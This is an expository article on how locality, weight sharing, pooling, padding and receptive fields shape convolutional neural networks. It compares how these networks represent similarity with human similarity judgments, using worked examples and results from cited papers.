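# Locality in convolutional neural networks and the structure of human visual similarity

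## Convolutional networks, locality and the idea of a similarity space

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a neural network whose layers apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image. Early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels, and later layers combine those responses over wider areas. This design is based on locality, the assumption that nearby pixels are more related than distant ones and should therefore be combined first.

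The idea came partly from biology. In experiments on cats and monkeys from 1959 onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the early visual cortex that respond to edges and bars within one small patch of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network, the Neocognitron, on this pattern in 1980. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues showed how to train such a network end to end, using handwritten ZIP codes. CNNs came to dominate computer vision after one achieved a breakthrough in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* still describes them as central to the field, alongside a newer design, the vision transformer.

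When a CNN is trained to name objects, its internal activations also provide a measure of how similar any two images are. This measure may not match human judgments of similarity. Any mismatch might come from the architecture or from the training images and task.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. A convolutional layer slides the filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Suppose a 3×3 filter for grey pictures has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) in the first two columns and bright (1) in the third,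 the sum is 3. Over an evenly bright patch, it is 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. In a CNN, the weights are set by training rather than by hand.

Sliding one filter over the picture gives one map of responses, a feature map. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps, or channels. The textbook section *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the full formula, which comes to this:

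$$R_m(s,t) = \beta_m + \sum_{c}\;\sum_{|p|\le r}\;\sum_{|q|\le r} W_{mc}(p,q)\,X_c(s+p,\;t+q)$$

$X$ is the input, with channel $c$ and position $(s,t)$, and $R$ is the output, with channel $m$. $W$ holds the filter weights, $\beta_m$ is the bias, a constant for each output channel, and $r$ is the filter's radius, which is 1 for a 3×3 filter. A simple nonlinear step usually follows, such as replacing negative results with zero. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

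The formula shows both assumptions of the CNN. The sums over the offsets $p$ and $q$ stop at $r$, so distant pixels cannot contribute (locality). $W$ does not depend on the position $(s,t)$, so every position uses the same weights (weight sharing).

### Counting the weights

The two assumptions are easy to confuse, and counting weights helps to distinguish them. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a family of CNNs, now usually called VGG, whose first layer applies 64 filters of size 3×3 to a 224×224 colour image. One pixel of padding on each side keeps the maps at full size, so the layer has 224 × 224 × 64, or about 3.2 million, output units. The table compares this layer with three alternatives that have the same input and output sizes.

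| Layer | How the count arises | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (neither assumption) | 150,528 inputs for each of 3.2 million units | about 480 billion |
| Locality without weight sharing | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs for each unit | about 87 million |
| Weight sharing without locality | a 447×447 filter for each of 3 × 64 channel pairs | about 38 million |
| Convolution (both) | 27 weights for each of 64 filters | 1,728 |

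With one bias for each output channel, the convolutional layer has 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the image. The figure of 447 arises because a unit at one edge of the image needs weights for pixels up to 223 places away in one direction, and a unit at the opposite edge needs as many in the other direction.

Either assumption on its own leaves tens of millions of weights. The 16-layer version of Simonyan and Zisserman's network has 138 million parameters, and a fully connected version of its first layer alone would need about 3,500 times as many. About 103 million of the 138 million are in the first fully connected layer, which comes after the convolutional layers.

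### Inductive bias

Many different rules will fit any finite set of training pictures. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it has seen the data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line through scattered points, which rules out every curve in advance. It also describes how a bias reduces flexibility but lets the learner manage with fewer examples. If the bias does not suit the data, performance suffers.

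The biases of convolution suit photographs well because neighbouring pixels vary together, more strongly the closer they are, and the statistics are much the same in every part of a picture. A fully connected network has no such biases. Applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of every image and retraining the network would leave its accuracy unchanged, although a person would see only static in the shuffled images.

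A CNN's inductive bias comes from both its architecture and its training. The optimisation algorithm, penalties on large weights and training on altered copies of images all favour some solutions over others. Two networks with identical layers can therefore have different biases, so any explanation of why a CNN treats some images as similar has to consider training as well as architecture.

### Equivariance, invariance and pooling

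Weight sharing makes convolution equivariant to shifts of the image. A function $f$ is equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, $f(T_vX) = T_vf(X)$, where $T_v$ shifts an image by $v$ pixels. It is invariant if the output does not change, $f(T_vX) = f(X)$. A map that marks where a cat's ear appears should be equivariant, while the answer to "is there a cat?" should be invariant.

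A convolutional layer is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, because it applies the same weights at every position. Conversely, any linear layer that is translation equivariant must be convolutional. For example, a linear layer that maps a row of eight numbers to another row of eight has 64 free weights. If the input is a single 1 among zeros, the output shows the weights that lead out of that position. Equivariance requires that moving the 1 one place along moves the output one place along, so the weights out of both positions must be the same. This leaves 15 free weights, one for each distance and direction between input and output. Locality is a separate restriction, and connecting each output only to the input at its own position and the immediate neighbours reduces the 15 weights to 3. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation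 equivariance*, therefore treats local connectivity as a design choice that equivariance does not imply.

Invariance requires a further operation. Pooling slides a window over each feature map and keeps the maximum or average value at each position. It has no weights to learn. The textbook section *Pooling* gives the example of a 4×4 map with a single response of 1, which 2×2 max-pooling reduces to a 2×2 map. If the response moves from the first column to the second, it stays in the same 2×2 block and the output doesn't change. If it moves one more column, it enters the next block and the pooled response moves to the next cell. Local pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts but does not provide invariance.

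Global pooling takes the maximum or average over the entire map, which discards position. Even then, a whole network is usually only approximately invariant to shifts, because of effects at the image border and strides (the distance the window moves at each step) greater than 1. Simonyan and Zisserman's networks pool five times with stride 2, which gives a combined stride of 32, so if global pooling were added, they would be exactly invariant only to shifts in multiples of 32 pixels.

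### The vision transformer as a comparison

To find out what convolution contributes, researchers need a capable network that largely lacks it. The usual choice is the vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image into patches, for instance 196 patches of 16×16 pixels from a 224×224 picture, and turns each patch into a vector. An operation called self-attention then lets every patch exchange information with every other, from the first layer on. The network adds a learned marker for each patch's position, but at the start of training these markers carry no information about which patches are neighbours. Some locality remains, since pixels within one patch enter together, and parts of each layer process the patches one at a time with shared weights. The ViT therefore still has some image-specific bias, though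 much less than a CNN.

### From activations to distances

Each layer of a trained network turns an image into a list of numbers, the activations of its units. The first fully connected layer of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks produces 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Images that produce nearly the same activations lie close together. The space is therefore a similarity space, in which the distance between two images represents how dissimilar they are.

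There is more than one way to measure the distance between two activation lists $x$ and $y$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line one,

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2}.$$

Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists, and it ignores overall strength. For the short lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), the Euclidean distance is about 3.7 and the correlation distance is 0. Distance also depends on the layer. If a cat moves ten pixels to the left, its pattern in an early feature map moves too, and a unit-by-unit comparison registers a large change. After global pooling, the points for the two images may almost coincide. A claim about a network's similarity therefore needs to specify both the layer and the measure.

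Psychologists were representing human similarity judgments as spaces well before this. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes multidimensional scaling, a method on which Roger Shepard published in 1962. It takes people's judgments of how similar things are and places the things as points so that the distances between them reflect those judgments.

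### Comparing two similarity spaces

The human similarity space and the network's space have different axes and scales, and no ready-made list matches the network's units to the qualities a person notices. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing two systems through their tables of pairwise dissimilarities over the same images. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* draws an analogy with Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which differ enormously in size but can still be compared by urban layout. *Representational geometry* explains that using the tables also means researchers don't have to match individual neurons with individual network units, which is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

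Images of a cat, a dog and a striped cushion are enough to show the procedure. Suppose a person rates the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and we measure the distance between each pair in some layer of a CNN. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Person | Network | Person's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| cat–cushion | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–cushion | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

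For the person the two animals belong together and the cushion is far from both. In the network's space the cat's nearest neighbour is the cushion, perhaps because both have stripes. To put a number on the disagreement, take the difference in rank for each pair (1, 2 and 1), square the differences and add them up, which gives 6. Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ pairs is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{3 \times 8} = -0.5.$$

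A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because researchers seldom have reason to expect a straight-line relation between two kinds of dissimilarity. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the raw numbers above gives about −0.13, which is much weaker than the rank correlation.

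Three images are too few to prove anything, because three pairs have only six possible orders, and half of them would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower. Actual studies use more images, and the number of pairs grows quickly. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which relates CNN layers to brain recordings, uses 24 objects and so has 276 pairs. Nili and colleagues require at least 20 images for one of their significance tests.

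### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human similarity would not score 1, because people differ from one another and their ratings are noisy. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given this variation. Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for it.

A second person in the example pays more attention to stripes and rates the three pairs 3, 7 and 8. This person's ranks are 1, 2 and 3, which correlate 0.5 with the first person's. The upper estimate of the ceiling comes from averaging the two people's ranks, which gives 1 for cat–dog and 2.5 for each of the cushion pairs. These averages correlate 0.87 with each person's ranks, and no other table has a higher average correlation. This estimate is too high because the averages include the same people they are compared with. The lower estimate comes from correlating each person with the average of everyone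 else. With only two people it is 0.5, which is too low because a small group gives a poor estimate of what people share. The ceiling lies between 0.5 and 0.87. The network correlates −0.5 with one person and 0.5 with the other, so its average of 0 is well below the ceiling.

A score of 0.4 can therefore be poor or excellent, depending on the ceiling. If the best available model scores below the ceiling, a better model could explain more. If it reaches a ceiling that is itself far below 1, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment. A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that the data cannot reject such a model, but that more data might reveal its remaining faults.

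### Why the difference matters for interpreting networks

A prototype network classifies a bird by measuring how close parts of the photograph lie to stored examples, and it explains the decision by showing the user the matches as "this looks like that". A user who takes "looks like" in the human sense will misread the explanation whenever the network's distances don't match human similarity. The user study *HIVE* (2021) found almost no correlation (0.06) between participants' similarity ratings and the scores of one such model, ProtoTree. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) found that crafted noise or traces of JPEG compression could make the explanations of another model, ProtoPNet, misleading. Users often cannot tell whether a high score reflects colour or shape, a problem that the review *This looks like what?* (2025) lists as unsolved. Asking people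 would be the natural check, but it is expensive. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead used LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures of visual similarity, and acknowledged that they are imperfect proxies. Both measures are built on CNN activations, with some fitting to human ratings, so the test assumes much of the agreement between networks and people that it is supposed to check.

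## How a convolutional network gives priority to nearby pixels

A CNN condenses each neighbourhood of pixels into a few numbers before it combines distant pixels. Filter widths, strides, pooling and training all affect how late the network combines distant pixels and how much a distant pixel then influences the result.

### The theoretical receptive field

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Its width follows from a recursion. Let $r_l$ be the width in pixels after layer $l$, with $r_0 = 1$, and let $k_l$ and $s_l$ be that layer's filter width and stride. Then

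$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

A layer with filters of width $k$ widens the receptive field by $k-1$ positions in the layer's input. If earlier layers have strides above 1, neighbouring positions in that input lie further apart in the image, so each extra position adds more pixels. Ten layers with 3-wide filters and stride 1 add 2 pixels each, which gives a receptive field 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 pixels wide.

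Araujo, Norris and Sim solved the recursion in closed form and computed the receptive fields of well-known networks in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). In Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network, a 3×3 filter in the first block widens the receptive field by 2 pixels. The same filter in the fifth block widens it by 32, because it follows four pooling steps of stride 2. By the last pooling layer the field is 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel image. In the later, very deep networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the field is much wider than the image, at 483 and 1,507 pixels.

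By this measure, locality has disappeared by the final layer of almost any recent network. Araujo and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet rises roughly with the logarithm of the field's width, and they conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for good recognition. But the recursion determines only which pixels can affect a unit, and doesn't distinguish those at the edge of the field from those at the centre.

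### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence on a unit as the derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, or how much the value changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is more than negligible.

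Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the top unit. In the ten-layer example, taken in one dimension with equal weights and no nonlinear steps, a path can go one place left, straight up, or one place right at each layer. The outermost pixel has only one path to the unit, which has to step inwards at every layer. The pixel directly below the unit has 8,953 paths, since steps to the left and right can cancel out, so it has 8,953 times the influence of the outermost pixel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, and the central pixel has about 80 million times the influence of a corner pixel. The middle 11×11 block makes up 27% of the 21×21 field and carries 94% of the total influence.

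Path counts of this kind behave like a random walk, and by the central limit theorem they approach a bell curve as layers are added. One step spread evenly over $k$ positions has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of $n$ independent steps add up, so the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For ten 3-wide layers this is about 2.6 pixels, in a field 21 pixels wide.

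The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the formula implies that the spread grows only with the square root of that number. The effective field therefore takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field as layers are added, which Luo and colleagues found surprising. Forty 3-wide layers have a field of 81 pixels and a spread of 5.2, only twice the spread of ten layers. Widening the filter increases the spread more efficiently. A single layer with a 21-wide filter covers the same 21 pixels as ten 3-wide layers, but its spread is 6.1.

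Real filters do not have equal weights. With random weights of mean zero, positive and negative influences cancel on average, but Luo and colleagues showed that the variance of the influence follows the same bell curve. Extending this result to nonlinear steps requires an extra assumption of independence, so they also ran simulations. The size of the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56 (0.5 was predicted), and its share of the theoretical field fell as depth to the power −0.43 (−0.5 was predicted).

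A CNN's centre-weighted receptive field loosely resembles the fovea, the small area of the retina that gives humans sharp central vision. A person has one fovea in each eye and moves it around the scene, whereas a CNN applies the same field at every position at once, so no part of the image is peripheral for the network as a whole.

### Strides, shortcuts and training

Strides widen the effective field as well as the theoretical one. If the first of the ten layers has a stride of 2, every later step covers two pixels, so the theoretical field grows from 21 to 39 pixels and the spread from 2.6 to 5.0. Luo and colleagues saw the effective field widen markedly when they gave three of fifteen layers a stride of 2. Dilated filters, which leave gaps between the positions they cover, had a similar effect. According to *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), the effective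 field of a ResNet-50, averaged over 5,000 photographs, grows from one stage to the next by about the ratio of the strides.

Skip connections, or shortcuts, instead narrow the spread. A shortcut adds a layer's input directly to its output, so a path through it makes no sideways step. If the shortcut and an equal-weight filter contribute equally at each of the ten layers, the variance of each step halves and the spread falls from 2.6 pixels to 1.8. ResNets have shortcuts around all their main blocks, which is one reason their very large theoretical receptive fields are a poor guide to which pixels they use.

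Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of a street scene. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards. The effective field of a second ResNet, trained to classify 32×32 images, also grew much larger during training but did not fill the image, although the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide.

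A network's effective field before training seems to depend only on its architecture. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), on networks that predict a whole function from a few of its points, compares untrained networks on different inputs and finds nearly identical effective fields. How much training then changes the field depends on the task and what improves performance on it. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026), the researchers enlarged the filters of CNNs that mark blood vessels in medical images. Once wider filters no longer improved the marking, the effective field largely stopped growing, and the networks used a shrinking share of the field available to them.

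### Large kernels

Some recent CNNs use much wider filters, or kernels, because filter width enlarges the effective field faster than depth does. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known early example, RepLKNet, which has kernels of up to 31×31. Each large kernel is depth-wise, meaning that it processes only one channel. Enlarging the kernels from 3×3 throughout to between 13×13 and 31×31 therefore adds only 10% to the number of parameters and 19% to the computation.

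The researchers compared effective fields on 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels. For each trained network, they found the smallest rectangle of input pixels that accounts for a given share of the total influence on the central unit of the last layer.

| Network | Kernel width | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | mostly 3 | 3.2% of the image | 22.4% |
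| ResNet-152 | mostly 3 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 13 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 13 to 31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

Adding 51 layers barely changed the area containing half of the influence, while widening the kernels multiplied it by about ten. The gain in accuracy depended on the task. Going from 3×3 to the largest kernels raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 83.1%, and nearly all of that gain was already there at 13×13. On ADE20K, which requires labelling every pixel of a scene, the score rose from 46.0 to 49.2 and was still improving beyond 13×13. Naming the main object in a photograph apparently needs less long-range context than labelling a whole scene. Wider kernels may also change which cues a network relies on. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) reports that UniRepLKNet makes 20% more of its decisions by overall shape than its predecessor, RepLKNet.

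Large kernels worked well only with additions that largely restored small-scale processing. Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MobileNet V2, a small CNN. With shortcuts, 13×13 kernels raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5%. Without shortcuts, they lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0%, and the researchers observed that such a network has difficulty capturing local detail. They also trained a 3×3 kernel alongside each large one and merged the two after training, which raised the 13×13 network's accuracy to 73.2%. When they pre-trained a large model on 73 million images, they could leave out the small kernels without hurting performance.

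Photographs may favour small filters, but Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* that part of the difficulty with large ones comes from the optimiser. Optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for these networks, move every weight by about the same amount at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Because feature values are mostly positive, the gradients of all the weights in a kernel tend to share a direction, and the whole kernel rises or falls together. One step can therefore shift the output of a 31×31 kernel 961 times as far as that of a 1×1 kernel. Keeping training stable requires a lower learning rate, which slows the learning of the kernel's pattern.

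Their remedy is to store each kernel as a mixture of cosine patterns, one of which is flat, so that a single parameter sets the kernel's average. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2% in a CNN with kernels of up to 31×31. In networks that sharpen blurred photographs, the benefit grew from 0.05 decibels with 3×3 kernels to 0.40 with 17×17 kernels. So some of the practical advantage of small filters has come from the optimiser rather than from the statistics of images.

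Researchers still disagree about whether the bell curve is worth keeping. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, argue that very large kernels disrupt the smooth decline of influence with distance, and that closer pixels should count for more. They combine 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels to widen the field while keeping its bell shape. Their 30-million-parameter network reaches 84.2% on ImageNet, against 83.2% for a UniRepLKNet of similar size. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the field's shape, because Wang and Xi built their module into an existing network, InternImage, which reaches 83.5% without it.

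### Pooling order and interactions between pixels

To detect that a face is symmetric, a network must compare each pixel on the left with its counterpart on the right. Adding up each pixel's separate influence on a unit does not make this comparison. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) studies which groups of pixels a network can relate in complex ways.

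Their measure is the separation rank. Divide the pixels into two groups, $I$ and $J$, and write the network's output $h$ as a sum of products in which each factor depends on one group only:

$$h(x) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{R} g_\nu(x_I)\, g'_\nu(x_J).$$

The smallest $R$ that makes this possible is the separation rank. If it is 1, the output is a single product, and the network cannot represent whether the two groups fit together. A higher rank allows a more complicated dependence between the groups. Cohen and Shashua proved their results for convolutional arithmetic circuits, CNNs that pool by multiplying values instead of taking their maximum or average, because products make exact calculation possible.

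A small example network takes a row of eight pixels with ten features each, and has ten channels in every layer and pooling windows that each cover two neighbours. The last pooling step joins the left half of the row to the right half through ten channels, so the output is a sum of at most ten products and the separation rank between the halves is at most 10. The separation rank between the odd-numbered and even-numbered pixels can reach 10,000, because each of the four windows in the first pooling step contains one pixel from each group and can multiply the rank by ten. The network can therefore model far more complex relations between neighbours than between halves.

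For a 32×32 image with two features per pixel, a network with 2×2 windows can reach a rank of at least 2²⁵⁶ between the black and white squares of a chessboard pattern. Between the top and bottom halves of the image, the rank cannot exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which was at most 128 in Cohen and Shashua's experiments. A shallow network that pools the whole image in one step does not favor either division, but its rank cannot exceed its number of channels for any division.

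The shape of the pooling windows determines which pixels get priority. Cohen and Shashua compared ordinary 2×2 windows with "mirror" windows, which pool each position with its reflections across the middle of the image. They trained networks on 20,000 images of random blobs with holes to judge either how closed a blob was, which depends on neighbouring pixels, or whether it was symmetric. Ordinary pooling did clearly better on closedness and mirror pooling clearly better on symmetry. The pattern was the same in CNNs with standard nonlinear steps and max or average pooling, which the proofs do not cover. The theory describes limits on what a network of a given size can represent, but which of the available relations it learns depends on training.

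### Padding and absolute position

Because of weight sharing, a filter responds to the same pattern in the same way everywhere except at the border of the image. There, part of the filter hangs over the edge, and most CNNs fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. For example, applying the filter (1, 1, 1) to a row of eight pixels that all have the value 1 gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second layer with the same filter gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. Although the pixels are identical, the responses depend on distance from the edge, and each layer extends this effect one position further inwards.

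Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained networks encode position. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the input. The output's correlation with this target was 0.74 for Simonyan and Zisserman's 16-layer network and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly on the pixels. For ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.99 on entirely black images, so the position signal does not depend on the image's content. In the 16-layer network, the correlation was much higher for the fifth block (0.66) than for the first (0.10), as expected if the signal spreads in from the edges.

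When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the 16-layer network, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding is therefore a major source of the signal, although the test is imperfect because the network had learned its weights with padding and, as *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020) notes, removing padding also shrinks the output maps considerably. That study instead replaced the zeros with a reflection of the image, which keeps the maps at full size, and found that zero padding provides position information more effectively than reflection does. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reaches the same conclusion after comparing zero padding with reflecting the image, repeating its edge pixels and wrapping it around.

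According to *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022), padding leaves a significantly stronger position pattern in trained networks than in the same networks before training. The training objective also affects the strength of the signal. The correlation was 0.98 for a 16-layer network that Islam and colleagues trained to label every pixel, compared with 0.74 under a different objective. However, a network that carries position information may not depend on it. The segmentation network in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* relied little on position when its images were undamaged.

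Large kernels make border effects worse. When a 13-wide kernel slides over a feature map only 7 units wide, the leftmost unit uses the kernel's middle column of weights and the six to its right. The rightmost unit uses the middle column and the six to its left, so the two units share only the middle column. Ding, Zhang and colleagues point out that translation equivariance no longer strictly holds in such a layer, even though the layer is formally a convolution.

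### From locality to distance

A simple example shows how these mechanisms affect a similarity space. One long row of pixels is dark (0) except for a single bright pixel (1) somewhere in the middle. A second row is the same, except that the bright pixel has moved a few places. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the two rows for the raw pixels, after one and after two layers that blur each row with the filter (1, 2, 1)/4, and finally after global pooling.

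| Stage | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 4 | Shift of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| One blurring layer | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Two blurring layers | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Global pooling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the raw pixels, the rows differ in exactly two places however far the bright pixel moves, so the distance between them is always √2. Blurring turns the bright pixel into the pattern (1, 2, 1)/4. After a shift of one place, the difference between the two patterns is (1, 1, −1, −1)/4, which has length 0.50. The distance grows with the shift until the patterns no longer overlap, at a shift of three. A second layer extends this range to five places. Locality therefore makes the distance depend on how far the pixel has moved, but only within the reach of the receptive field.

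The distance between two images depends on the filter's weights as well as its reach. With the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) in place of the blur, the distances for shifts of 1, 2 and 3 are 2.00, 2.45 and 2.00, so a shift of three produces a smaller distance than a shift of two. Training sets the weights, and so determines how the distance varies within the range fixed by the architecture.

After global pooling, the distance is 0 because both rows contain the same responses in different places. Padding and strides create exceptions. With padding, if the bright pixel moves to the end of the row, a quarter of its blurred pattern falls outside the row, and the sum of the responses drops from 1 to 0.75. In a trained network, position can also survive averaging because, as *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) argues, CNNs encode it in which channels respond.

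Pooling also discards the arrangement of two bright pixels if no filter covers both. If the pixels are adjacent, a 3-wide filter can respond to the pair, and the response survives pooling. If they are ten places apart in one row and twenty in another, no 3-wide filter covers both pixels, so every pooled response is the same for the two rows. A person would immediately see that one gap is twice as wide as the other. Bag-of-local-features networks, which add up evidence from small patches, have this limit by design. In an ordinary deep CNN, the receptive field eventually spans both gaps, although pixels near its edge have very little influence on the result.

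## What locality contributes to learning, and whether it can be removed

A fully connected network can compute anything a CNN can, because a convolution is a linear operation and a fully connected layer can perform any linear operation on its inputs. But CNNs are much better at classifying photographs, and the number of weights does not explain the gap. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network at many sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the CNNs did better at every size. The advantage must therefore lie in which solutions training finds and how many examples it needs.

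### A pattern in a fixed place

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a problem in which locality decides whether training succeeds at all. The input is a row of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on $k$ consecutive values starting at a fixed position $j$:

$$f(x) = g(x_j, x_{j+1}, \dots, x_{j+k-1}).$$

They call such a function a $k$-pattern. The learner knows neither the position $j$ nor the rule $g$.

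A CNN with filters of width $k$ learns the function by gradient descent in polynomial time if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. A window of $k$ values has only $2^k$ possible contents. With enough random filters, each of these contents will have some filters that respond only to it, even before training. For $k = 7$ there are 128 possible contents, and by the formula in the proof, about 8,000 filters cover all of them with 95% probability. The output layer only has to pick out the right position and weight the filters there according to $g$, which is a linear problem.

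The proof does not use weight sharing, so it also applies to a locally connected network, which has the same small windows as the CNN but separate weights for each window.

For a fully connected network, $k$ neighbouring inputs are no easier to find than any other $k$ inputs, because its random starting weights favour no ordering. Suppose $g$ is the parity, meaning the product of the $k$ values. There is one such product for every choice of $k$ positions, and the products are all uncorrelated with one another, so a random hidden unit has on average almost no correlation with any particular one. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that the expected squared gradient on the output weights, at the start of training, is at most

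$$\frac{c^2 q}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $q$ is the number of hidden units and $c$ the largest value a unit can take. With $n = 100$ and $k = 7$, the denominator is 16 billion. Gradient descent has practically nothing to follow unless the network is enormous.

They also tested this on strips of handwritten digits, with the parity of the middle three digits as the label. The CNN and the locally connected network did well at every length, while the fully connected network did no better than chance on strips of 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short strips, but all three did poorly on long ones.

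Knowing which inputs are neighbours helps a great deal in this problem. If the order of the inputs is unknown, automatically searching for a better architecture doesn't help, because the task becomes learning a function of $k$ arbitrary inputs, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time when $k$ is about $\log n$.

### A signal that can move

A $k$-pattern always sits in the same place, so weight sharing has nothing to contribute. In photographs, a cat can appear anywhere. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, analysed a task that allows for this. An image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each ($k$ now counts patches). One patch $i$, chosen at random for each image, contains a fixed but unknown signal $w^*$, multiplied by the label $y = \pm 1$, and everything else is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

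$$x^{(i)} = y\,w^* + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x^{(j)} = \varepsilon_j \;\text{ for } j \neq i.$$

The task is to recover $y$. Each of the three networks has $k$ hidden units, sets to zero any response weaker than a learned threshold, and adds up the rest. In the fully connected network, every unit receives the whole image. In the locally connected network, each unit receives one patch and has its own weights. In the CNN, each unit also receives one patch, but the units share one set of weights. The table gives the number of training images each network needs to reach a fixed error. The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so mainly the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

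| Network | Images needed | With $k = d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least of order $\sigma^2k^2d$ | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between $\sigma^2kd$ and $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most of order $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | 200 |

(One statement of the theorem for locally connected networks prints $k^2d$ as the lower bound. The proof arrives at $kd$, and $k^2d$ would exceed the upper bound.)

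Of $m$ training images, only about $m/k$ show the signal in any given patch. A fully connected network has to learn the signal almost independently for each patch. Each time, it must find one direction in $kd$ dimensions, because its architecture doesn't specify where the patches begin. This takes about $\sigma^2kd$ images for each of the $k$ patches. A locally connected network reduces each search to $d$ dimensions, which removes one factor of $k$. In a CNN, all $m$ images also help to set the same $d$ weights, which removes the other. By this reasoning, the CNN should need about $d$ images, not $k + d$. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, but suggest that fast algorithms may in fact require it.

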